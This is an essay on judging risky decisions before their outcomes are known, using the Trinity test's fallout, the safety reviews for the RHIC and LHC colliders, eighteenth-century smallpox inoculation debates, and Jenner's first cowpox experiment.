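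In 2020 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated the radiation doses that New Mexicans had received, partly by asking older residents what people in their communities ate and drank in the 1940s, including milk and vegetables. They concluded that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers over 75 years, mostly of the thyroid. The uncertainty is large because the researchers had to use these memories in place of measurements. Doctors also cannot tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the test, because a cancer caused by radiation generally looks like any other.

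A disaster of this kind is easy to overlook when judging how a test turned out. If several hundred people had died in New Mexico on the morning of the Trinity test, nobody would say it had turned out well, but the same number of deaths can go unnoticed when they are spread over decades and hidden among many other cancers. An outcome can bias judges only after somebody has found out what it was, and in 1945 the people best placed to do so had reasons to keep the whole matter secret.

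The US government was slow to compensate people who lived near the Trinity test. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered payments to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site, in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona. It left out people downwind of Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived and widened it, and New Mexicans who were present during the years of atmospheric testing and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000.

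The families of people who have since died can also claim under the 2025 law, which came into force almost exactly eighty years after the test. The payments do not show that the decision to test was wrong, because a government may owe compensation for a risk that it was right to take. The written warning from the project's own scientists is stronger evidence about the decision. They foresaw the danger to the towns, and the army prepared for it, but nobody told the people who lived there. All of this would have been true even if the wind had carried all the dust away from the towns.

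## The chance that a safety argument is flawed: particle colliders

Bridgman had complained to Bethe that nobody can foresee everything in unexplored territory. The same objection came up half a century later in a dispute over two particle colliders. A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny space. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The far more energetic Large Hadron Collider (LHC) belongs to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists wrote safety reviews of both machines before switching them on.

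One fear was that a collision would make a strangelet, a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat this until it had converted the whole Earth. Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might push a small region into a lower one. That region would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The third fear was that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that sank into the Earth and swallowed it.

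### Collisions that nature has already made

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with planets and stars for billions of years. Some hit the Earth with energies equivalent to a collider of more than 100 trillion electron volts (TeV), while CERN designed the LHC for 14 TeV. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, they should have done so many times already. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) made this argument the core of CERN's safety case.

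In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its iron-rich surface. They calculated that iron nuclei from space had struck iron there about 10^28 times, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years.

The comparison is not exact, because most of those lunar collisions had less energy than RHIC's and involved iron instead of gold. Two beams that meet head-on can also leave their debris almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends its debris onwards so fast that a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers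 see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so the three physicists put the chance that ten years of RHIC would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million.

### Three layers of argument about black holes

The 1999 review dismissed black holes in a few lines. It calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10^22, and called anything close to the necessary strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But by 2001 some theorists were predicting that the LHC might make black holes, because hidden extra dimensions of space could make gravity much stronger at short range. RHIC's collisions were probably still too weak, but the review's general argument no longer held. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN group argued in 2003 that any black holes would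 evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should lose energy and shrink. After some physicists questioned that as well, a more elaborate analysis followed in 2008.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives several reasons for confidence in collider safety, each of which applies if the previous one fails. The first is that the black holes should decay. In quantum physics a heavy object breaks up unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects these black holes, so they should last about 10^-27 seconds.

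Even if the black holes did not decay, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived for billions of years. A danger therefore remains only if black holes lose their charge but do not decay, and nobody knows of a consistent theory in which that happens.

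If a cosmic ray made a neutral black hole, it would fly through the Earth and the Sun, but white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop it. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast such black holes would grow, assuming the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the dense stars.

| Extra dimensions | Growth inside the Earth | Effect on dense stars |
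|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick | White dwarfs would last only a few thousand years |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | Much the same as with one |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | A white dwarf would be gone within about 80 million years |
| 4 or more | About 100 billion years | A neutron star would be gone within about 10 million years |

The Sun has about five billion years left, so black holes matter only if they could consume the Earth in less time than that. To grow that fast, they would require extra dimensions that strengthen gravity out to at least 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). But if extra dimensions strengthened gravity beyond about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be over a billion years old. The two limits overlap, so one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten without leaving a gap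 between them. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

### From one in a billion to one in a million

That conclusion holds only if the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and its probability is the sum of both:

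P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Of these numbers, a safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Among a billion such cases, a million would have flawed arguments, and 1,000 of those would end in catastrophe. The sound arguments would add about one more. The risk is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from argument failure. Even if a report puts P(X|A) at zero, the second term, which is the risk from a flawed argument, stays the same.

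Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out heating by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo as an example of a model error, using the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another used metric.

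All three parts have to be right, so their probabilities multiply. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough guide to P(not A). One study of biomedical research estimated that between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, although physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

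The strangelet bound from exploding stars needs about 30 steps of reasoning. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues point out that this is far larger than the bound itself, 2 in a billion per year. However, a mistake in the paper would not necessarily mean a catastrophe, so the extra risk exceeds the bound only if a flawed argument leaves more than about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of disaster (0.3% divided by 1.5 million is 2 in a billion).

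They reply to several objections. One is that uncertainty about an argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. This is true for moderate risks, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another is that every argument might be flawed, so no reassurance could be enough. They answer that independent arguments help, since two that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing will both fail only one time in a million.

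A third objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil is as likely to cause one as dropping it. They also accept that their own paper may be mistaken. But even someone 90% sure that it is should put the risk in the example at 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the reported figure.

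For the LHC, they supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more work done before anyone treated CERN's review as settling the question.

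This is the weakest part of their case, because nobody knows how to estimate P(X|not A). An unsound argument often has a true conclusion, as the 1999 dismissal of black holes at RHIC probably did. Physics gives no reason to expect these disasters, so a mistake in one proof of safety need not make them likely, and many physicists would put the chance far below 0.15%. But anyone who relies on such a low figure should explain where it comes from.

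The reviews at both laboratories were also not fully independent. Mangano worked at CERN and was one of the five people who wrote its 2008 review. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at Brookhaven could have helped its rival CERN. Judges never tested the evidence either. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how lawsuits against the LHC failed on questions of jurisdiction, and observes that every potential expert witness had a personal stake.

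### How reassuring is a bound?

Kent multiplied a bound of 2 in 100 million by the roughly six billion people alive at the time and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the Moon's survival, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", though it is the ordinary way to calculate expected loss.

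Kent stressed that these were upper bounds, not estimates. A bound rules out risks above a certain size, but the true risk could be anywhere below it and could well be zero. Still, someone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. Kent criticized the first version of the Brookhaven review on these grounds, because it described limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

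He later suggested how the Brookhaven authors might have gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, then on one set of their assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's survival would be practically impossible. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

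After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring phrases. Their revised paper gave tighter bounds but declined to judge what level of risk was acceptable, and it based the safety case on theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets do not exist or could not form at RHIC. Kent called this an adequate scientific response, but objected that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, which was still on Brookhaven's website in April 2003. Kent's own paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, an error he corrected only in 2015, after a query from Johnson.

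The theoretical arguments and the cosmic-ray bounds also share some assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could weaken both. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already found several hypothetical ways the bounds could fail, none of which affected the theoretical arguments.

### A flaw found five years late

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out another problem. Even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets, any observers would be on a surviving planet, so the Earth's long history cannot show that such disasters are rare. By their reasoning, even a universe in which vacuum decay sterilised a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years would look the same to its few surviving inhabitants.

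One remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed observers on Earth. The other planets have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and neither have the distant planets that astronomers see crossing in front of their stars. The survival of the white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument is good evidence for the same reason, unlike the survival of the Earth and the Sun.

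Vacuum decay needs a different approach, because it would spread at the speed of light and arrive without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom based theirs on the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were common, most regions would be destroyed early, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once in a billion years. Natural collisions of the relevant kind outnumber those in accelerators by at least 1,000 to 1, according to the Brookhaven review, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

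With six billion people, that is at most 0.006 expected deaths a year, far below Kent's figure of 120 over a decade. But this figure, too, depends on an argument, which uses a model of when planets formed and contested reasoning about observers. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a proven flaw in a safety case that experts had already accepted.

### What the running record adds

RHIC's last beams collided on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). The radio station WSHU (2026) reported that the collider produced more than 300 trillion collisions over its lifetime. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper limit of about 1 in 100 trillion on the risk of disaster per collision. But if the risk were at that limit, we would expect three disasters in another 300 trillion collisions. The whole run amounts to one successful 25-year trial,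 which rules out only an extremely high risk of disaster per run.

Observer selection may weaken even this evidence, but philosophers dispute whether survival would then be no evidence at all. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. He could wonder about this only because he survived, but he would still be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. People alive in 2000 were in a similar position, because they existed before RHIC started and could have died. Its run is therefore better evidence than the Earth's past, which began before there were observers.

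The dispute hardly affects the verdict on RHIC. Suppose someone in 2000 thought it equally likely that the collider was harmless and that it carried a risk of 2 in 100 million. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the collider carried this risk falls from 50% to 49.9999995%; otherwise it stays at 50%.

The Earth's survival since the LHC's first collisions in 2009 is even weaker evidence about the risk of slow disasters, because far too little time has passed to test for them. A stable black hole in a world with two extra dimensions could take tens of thousands of years to threaten the Earth, and everything would look normal for most of that time. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz gave a separate bound for strangelets that would destroy the Earth gradually over a billion years, which was 100 times weaker than their main bound.

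Direct searches are more informative. An evaporating black hole would scatter many energetic particles in a distinctive pattern, and physicists at the LHC's ATLAS and CMS detectors have looked for that pattern without finding any black holes. Selection does not bias this evidence, because the physicists would have survived an evaporating black hole and could have reported it. The result is evidence against the LHC making such black holes. It is weaker evidence against a stable, neutral black hole, which would not evaporate and would show up only as missing energy.

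RHIC's measurements have helped in a similar way. Ellis and colleagues noted that the particles it produced fitted simple thermodynamic models, which make strangelets very unlikely at the LHC. The 1999 review had described the hot matter that physicists hoped to create as a gas of nearly free particles, but Dunlop and Fischer (2026) recount in *The many lives of RHIC* that it unexpectedly behaved like an almost frictionless liquid. The case against strangelets did not depend on that description, but the surprise shows that experts could draw wrong conclusions from their own theory.

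CERN's main safety review appeared in 2008, before the LHC's first collisions. It drew on cosmic rays, stars and data from other machines rather than a record of safe running, so readers could judge it before the outcome was known. Less reassuringly, Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that their result was a "foregone conclusion". He may only have meant that the physics was already convincing. Seven years earlier, Kent had said that scientists should not treat a risk analysis as a "foregone conclusion".

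A more powerful collider would need a new safety argument. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the black hole calculations for a proposed 100 TeV collider, about seven times the LHC's design energy. They reassessed how many black holes the Earth might trap and what white dwarfs and neutron stars can rule out, rather than treating the LHC's harmless years as evidence that the new collider would be safe.

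## Immediate danger against later benefit: smallpox inoculation

Unlike the physicists at Brookhaven and CERN, eighteenth-century doctors had deaths to count, because smallpox killed so often. In large European cities, almost everyone who reached adulthood had caught the disease, usually as a child, and it killed about one in seven or eight of those it infected. Survivors were immune for life, though some were left scarred or blind.

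Inoculation, or variolation, gave people that immunity on purpose. The inoculator put matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin. Most patients had a mild case and were then safe, but a few died, and any of them could pass ordinary smallpox to other people while they were ill. People in China, India, Africa and the Ottoman Empire had long used the method when Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of a British ambassador to Constantinople, introduced it to London in 1721. Parents who chose it exposed a healthy child to a small risk of death within weeks to avoid a larger risk spread over years.

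### Boston in 1721

In April 1721 a ship brought smallpox to Boston, a town of about 10,600 people that had not had an epidemic for nineteen years. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather knew of inoculation from Onesimus, an African man he had held in slavery, and from reports in the Royal Society's journal. He urged the town's physicians to try it, but only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. On 26 June Boylston inoculated his six-year-old son and two people he held in slavery, a man and a small boy, and all three recovered.

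William Douglass, the only physician in Boston with a medical degree, led the opposition. He thought the evidence was hearsay, and he warned that inoculated patients would spread the disease. Others thought that deliberately making someone ill interfered with God's will, and some distrusted the method because it came from Africa. The town's officials told Boylston to stop, but he carried on. In November somebody threw a lit grenade into Mather's house with a note threatening to inoculate him with it, but the grenade failed to explode.

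When the epidemic ended in February 1722, 5,759 people had caught smallpox and 844 of them, or 14.7%, had died. Boylston had inoculated roughly 250 people (Sloane Letters' *Zabdiel Boylston to Hans Sloane* also gives this figure), and six of them, or 2.4%, had died. He published his results in London in 1726.

The comparison favours inoculation, but it has two weaknesses. The 14.7% is the death rate among people who caught smallpox, and someone who refused inoculation might never have caught it. Dividing the 844 deaths by the whole population, including people already immune, gives 8%, which is still more than three times Boylston's rate. His rate is also uncertain. With only six deaths among 250 patients, the true risk could plausibly have been as high as 5%.

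Boylston's patients also chose inoculation or had it chosen for them, so they may have been healthier or better fed than the rest of the town. But he was working during an epidemic, and some of them had probably caught smallpox before he inoculated them, so inoculation might not have caused all six deaths.

Contagion is the most serious problem, because anyone who died after catching smallpox from one of Boylston's patients would count as a death from natural smallpox. Douglass argued that the previous epidemic had spread slowly over ten to twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people, and he blamed inoculation for the faster spread in 1721. An 1811 letter to the *Medical and Physical Journal*, *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, defends his claim. But Boston had grown since the previous epidemic, and the disease had been spreading for two months before Boylston started inoculating.

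At the Boston death rates, inoculation cut the risk of death by about 12 percentage points for someone who would otherwise certainly have caught smallpox. If that person infected one neighbour who would otherwise have escaped, the neighbour's risk of death rose by almost 15 points, more than the inoculation had saved. In the middle of an epidemic few neighbours would have escaped anyway, but in a healthy town a single inoculation could start an outbreak. Another letter of 1811, *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, describes a case from 1796 in which a shopkeeper's inoculated child infected seventeen people, eight of whom died.

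### The first counts in England

In August 1721 doctors in London inoculated six prisoners at Newgate who were waiting to be hanged and agreed in return for a pardon. All six survived. At 95% confidence, six survivals out of six rule out only death rates above about 39%, so the experiment could not show that inoculation was safer than smallpox.

Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, soon reported larger numbers, with no deaths among 61 people he had inoculated and 636 deaths among 3,405 people with natural smallpox. By the rule of three, the upper limit on his patients' risk of dying from inoculation was about 5%. James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, then asked practitioners to send him their results and received more than 60 replies. According to *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* (Tröhler, 2020), Jurin put the chance of dying at roughly 1 in 50 from inoculation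 and 1 in 7 or 8 from natural smallpox. If Jurin's estimate for inoculation was right, Nettleton had about a 29% chance of seeing no deaths among his 61 patients, so his perfect record was partly luck.

### Bernoulli's calculation

The French remained suspicious of inoculation for decades. In 1754 the scientist Charles-Marie de La Condamine told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that people should decide about inoculation by comparing the risks (Gosztonyi, 2021, *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*). Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician trained as a physician, took up the suggestion. His memoir was read to the Academy in 1760 and is available in English, with a commentary by the epidemic modeller Sally Blower, as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004).

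Bernoulli wanted to know how much longer people would live on average without smallpox. Subtracting the smallpox deaths was not enough, because a child saved from smallpox might die of something else. Nor did the registers record how old the victims of smallpox were. He therefore made four assumptions:

- Anyone who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 8 chance of catching it each year, whatever their age.
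- It kills 1 in 8 of those who catch it, whatever their age.
- Nobody catches it twice.
- Other diseases kill people at the same rate whether or not they have had smallpox.

For the number of people alive at each age, he used a table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up for the city of Breslau, and he started with 1,300 newborns. Let *P* be the number still alive at age *x*, and *s* the number of those who have not yet had smallpox. Infection reduces *s*, and so do other diseases. But other diseases reduce *P* in the same proportion, so they cancel out of the ratio *P*/*s*. If *q* stands for this ratio, it grows at a yearly rate of (*q* − 1/8)/8, starting from 1 at birth. Solving for *s* gives:

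*s* = 8*P* / (7*e*^(*x*/8) + 1)

For example, 732 of the 1,300 children are still alive at age five. Since *e*^(5/8) is about 1.87, *s* is about 5,856 / 14.1, so 416 of them can still catch smallpox. Each year an eighth of this group falls ill, and an eighth of those die. By the age of 24, smallpox has killed 98 people, or about 1 in 13 of those born. This matched smallpox's share of all deaths in several European cities, but it was not an independent test, because Bernoulli chose his two values of 1 in 8 partly to fit such records.

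He then added the smallpox victims back into the table and assumed that they died of other diseases at the usual rate. To account for the danger of inoculation, he supposed that everyone was inoculated at birth and that 1 in 200 died from the procedure, a figure he considered very pessimistic.

| | Alive at 1 | Alive at 15 | Alive at 25 | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, no inoculation | 1,000 | 628 | 565 | 26 years 7 months |
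| Inoculation kills nobody | 1,017 | 705 | 644 | 29 years 9 months |
| Inoculation kills 1 in 200 | 1,012 | 701 | 641 | 29 years 7 months |
| Inoculation kills 100 in 943 | 909 | 630 | 576 | 26 years 7 months |

The last row shows the break-even risk, at which inoculation would neither lengthen nor shorten the average life. It is a little below 1 in 8 because people who die of natural smallpox have usually lived a few years first. Jurin's figure of 1 in 50 was far below that.

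Bernoulli argued that the state would gain even at the break-even point. Inoculation would then kill 138 of the 1,300 babies, but 11 more of the group would be alive at 25 than without inoculation, and the loss would fall on "children useless to the State". He estimated that ridding France of smallpox would let 25,000 more people a year reach the age of sixteen.

He also answered the fear of contagion. Universal inoculation would give smallpox to more people than nature did, by a ratio of 13 to 8, but he took the inoculated disease to be 13 times milder and four times less infectious. On those figures, natural smallpox spread 32 times as much infection. This argument works only if everyone is inoculated, so it would not have helped the shopkeeper's neighbours, who were unprotected.

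### D'Alembert's objections

Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, the French mathematician who co-edited the *Encyclopédie*, replied at the Academy in November 1760. He favoured inoculation too, but thought Bernoulli's calculation could not settle whether to have it. His first objection was that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it surely varied with age, and that a mathematical model was premature until someone had measured how.

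D'Alembert also objected to measuring success by average length of life. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), he imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live to 100. The average is 50 years, far more than a newborn could then expect, yet he asked who would buy a ticket. In ordinary life the risk of death is spread over a long time, but in the lottery a player faces all of it immediately.

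Inoculation was a milder version of this lottery. Someone who expects to live another 30 years and takes a 1 in 300 risk of dying this month gives up an average of 30/300 of a year, or about five weeks. The gain might be much larger, but d'Alembert pointed out that it would come at the end of life, when the person was old and infirm. He thought the timing of the danger and the benefit should count, but he knew of no rule for weighing it.

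Part of this argument rests on mistaking an average gain of about three years for three extra years that everyone receives in old age. Inoculation saves about 1 child in 13 from smallpox and gives that child about 40 more years, while the other 12 gain nothing.

D'Alembert's point about the immediate danger is stronger, and Bernoulli's own figures support it. A child who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying from it in the coming year, or about 1 in 770 in the coming month. The 1 in 200 risk from inoculation is nearly four times the monthly risk. Over about four months, the risk of waiting grows to equal the risk of inoculation, and after that it is greater. A parent who looks only one month ahead will therefore put off inoculation every month until the child catches smallpox. In Boston, where the epidemic was already spreading, the later danger was only weeks away, so d'Alembert's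 objection would have been much weaker.

D'Alembert also distinguished the state's choice from a parent's. A state is better off if inoculation kills a few babies but saves many more children. A father whose son dies after inoculation has helped to kill him, and the averages do not console him. If he does nothing and the boy dies of smallpox years later, he may feel that nature was responsible.

A government and a father also differ in how often they take the gamble. D'Alembert had proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Denis Diderot, his fellow editor, objected in *Sur deux mémoires de d'Alembert* (1761) that gamblers and merchants who ignore small advantages ruin themselves in the long run. A father with one son cannot rely on the long run the way a government that inoculates 100,000 children can.

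### Bernoulli's reply and later verdicts

Bernoulli took offence, partly because d'Alembert's criticism appeared in print in 1761, five years before the memoir. In a 1768 letter, printed in Dietz and Heesterbeek's *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (2002), he complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had stopped reading him. He had answered d'Alembert on one factual point in a 1765 addition to the memoir. D'Alembert had estimated that at most a quarter of living people had never had smallpox, and Bernoulli calculated 2 in 13.

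Bernoulli conceded little on the moral question. According to Tröhler, he believed that a reasonable citizen would choose whatever calculation showed to be rational. In the memoir he claimed that inoculation served the interests of both princes and fathers. For most fathers that was true if they cared about their children's chances over a whole lifetime. But Bernoulli supported this claim partly by counting how many useful adults the state would gain, which is no reason for a father to risk his son's life.

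Later data supported d'Alembert's point about age. Using death records from The Hague and fatality rates from Verona, Dietz and Heesterbeek found that the chance of catching smallpox peaked at around age seven, while the disease was least deadly at around 15. D'Alembert had also devised his own method, which needs only the numbers of deaths from a disease and of people alive at each age. Dietz and Heesterbeek consider it more widely applicable than Bernoulli's model because it works for cancer as well as infections, but they think Bernoulli's model explains more about how an infection behaves. Blower calls Bernoulli's memoir the first known mathematical analysis used to try to influence public health policy.

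Neither man's mathematics resolved the argument over immediate and deferred risk. Tröhler notes that the difficulties d'Alembert raised about how people experience risk still do not seem to have been solved mathematically. Doctors still face the problem of applying results from groups to a single patient.

### Princesses, rumours and Franklin's son

Most parents had never seen Jurin's tables and judged inoculation by the cases they had heard of. In April 1722 physicians inoculated two daughters of the Princess of Wales, who both recovered, and the practice became fashionable. Yet at a risk of 1 in 50, there was a 96% chance that both girls would survive, so their recovery was hardly evidence that inoculation was safe. In the same spring the Earl of Sunderland's two-year-old son died after inoculation, and so did a young servant of Lord Bathurst. These deaths frightened many people away, although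 some deaths were almost inevitable at that risk.

A single death soon after inoculation proved little, because the patient might have died anyway. In his *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760), Bernoulli calculated that about 1 four-year-old in 660 would die in any given fortnight, while a London hospital had lost 1 in 593 of its inoculated patients. He concluded that nobody had clearly shown any risk from inoculation done well. His comparison was too generous to inoculation, because the hospital's patients were of all ages and doctors usually turned away sick people.

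Bernoulli suspected that English inoculators had stopped treating newborns because the public would blame them for babies who would have died anyway. They usually waited until a child was about five. By that age, according to his table, smallpox had already killed half of the people it would ever kill. If he was right, children died of smallpox because inoculators feared outcome bias.

People who heard of several deaths sometimes had reason to question the official figures. Charles Murray, who wrote to the *Medical and Physical Journal* in 1812, had been told that inoculation killed 1 in 300 or even 1 in 500. *Mr. Murray on Small-Pox and Vaccination* describes how he then learned of several deaths within his own circle and began to make wider inquiries. This was sensible, because several deaths among a few acquaintances would be unlikely if inoculation killed only 1 in 500.

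Benjamin Franklin's four-year-old son Francis died of smallpox in Philadelphia in 1736. A rumour spread that inoculation had killed him, and Franklin published a denial because he feared the story would deter other parents. He explained that he had meant to inoculate Francis once the boy recovered from another illness. In his autobiography he wrote that he still bitterly regretted not inoculating him. Some parents refused inoculation because they felt they could never forgive themselves if it killed their child. Franklin told them that "the regret may be the same either way", so they should choose the safer course.

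Franklin's advice is a better answer to d'Alembert's father than Bernoulli's tables are, because it includes the grief a parent would feel whether the child died of inoculation or of smallpox. But Franklin's regret doesn't show that he decided badly. Inoculating a weakened child might have been more dangerous than waiting a few weeks, and if Francis had recovered in time to be inoculated, nobody would have thought the delay a mistake.

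### Who had good reasons at the time

When Boylston inoculated his son in June 1721, he had no death counts for the procedure, but he had reports from several distant places that broadly agreed. The epidemic was likely to reach most people who were not immune. If his son had only a 70% chance of catching smallpox that year, his risk of dying from it was about 10%, so inoculation would have been the better bet even if it killed 1 in 20. In the end, 6 of 250 patients died. That result does not make his choice in June any better, but it is strong evidence that his sources were right about the danger to the patient.

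Douglass was right that the reports were weak evidence and that inoculated people could spread smallpox. Boylston's low death rate was no answer to the second objection, because it covered only his patients and not the neighbours they could infect. But Douglass also needed to justify his own advice, which was to leave people to face natural smallpox. As the counts came in, his case against all inoculation became much harder to defend, though they did not weaken his case for isolating the patients.

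A villager in a place that smallpox rarely reached had good reason to refuse inoculation, and better reason to object if a neighbour's inoculation brought the disease in. Bernoulli's 1 in 8 yearly chance of infection came from large towns and did not apply to that villager. Supporters of inoculation still often treated every doubt as stupidity. According to Hektoen International (2021), the Marquis de Chastellux blamed the opposition on French reluctance to accept new opinions, and one of Voltaire's correspondents wondered how a calculation could fail to convince people.

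Inoculators could partly answer the objection by isolating patients until they were no longer infectious, and some later did so in special houses and hospitals. Edward Jenner's cowpox vaccine, announced in 1798, protected people without giving them smallpox they could pass on.

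## Who bears the risk: Jenner, Pasteur and self-experimenting doctors

On 14 May 1796 Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, took matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore and put it into the skin of James Phipps, a healthy boy of eight. Six weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox to see whether the cowpox had protected him, and the boy did not fall ill. To a modern reader, Jenner seems to have exposed a child to a deadly disease just to test a theory.

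Jenner's neighbours would have found the second step familiar, because smallpox inoculation was by then the usual way to protect a child. Some parishes inoculated everyone at once, and in *An Inquiry into the Causes and Effects of the Variolae Vaccinae* (1798) Jenner mentions a "general inoculation" near his home in 1795. Inoculation had also become safer since Jurin's day. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, put the later death rate at about 0.3%. William Woodville, the physician at London's smallpox hospital, expected one death in 600 to 800.

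If the cowpox had done nothing, Phipps would have had an ordinary inoculation, with its usual small risk and lifelong immunity afterwards. The experiment added only the cowpox, which could keep an adult in bed for several days but soon passed. Jenner could not usefully have tested it on himself, because he had been inoculated with smallpox as a boy and was already immune. He needed someone who had never had smallpox, which usually meant a child.

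The greatest danger to Phipps was that the cowpox would work, because its protection faded. Jenner wrote that cowpox left a person "for ever after secure", but *The origins of vaccination* (Boylston, 2013) reports that protection was complete for only three to five years in some people, and that one of Jenner's own patients caught severe smallpox ten years after vaccination. If the cowpox had failed, the smallpox inoculation Jenner gave Phipps afterwards would have protected him better in later life.

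### What the Royal Society saw

Before the experiment, Jenner had collected cases of people who had caught cowpox from cows and later did not react to smallpox inoculation. John Phillips, for example, had cowpox at nine and did not react when inoculated at 62. But when Jenner wrote up his findings in 1797, hoping the Royal Society would publish them, Phipps was the only person he had deliberately given cowpox.

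The surgeon Everard Home read Jenner's paper for the society's president, Sir Joseph Banks. *Edward Jenner's Unpublished Cowpox Inquiry and the Royal Society* (Baxby, 1999) prints Home's reply. Home suspected that the adults in the paper had never been susceptible to smallpox. He wrote that he might change his mind if 20 or 30 children had cowpox and then resisted smallpox inoculation, but "at present however I want faith". Baxby found no record that Jenner formally submitted the paper, so the society may have turned it down only in private.

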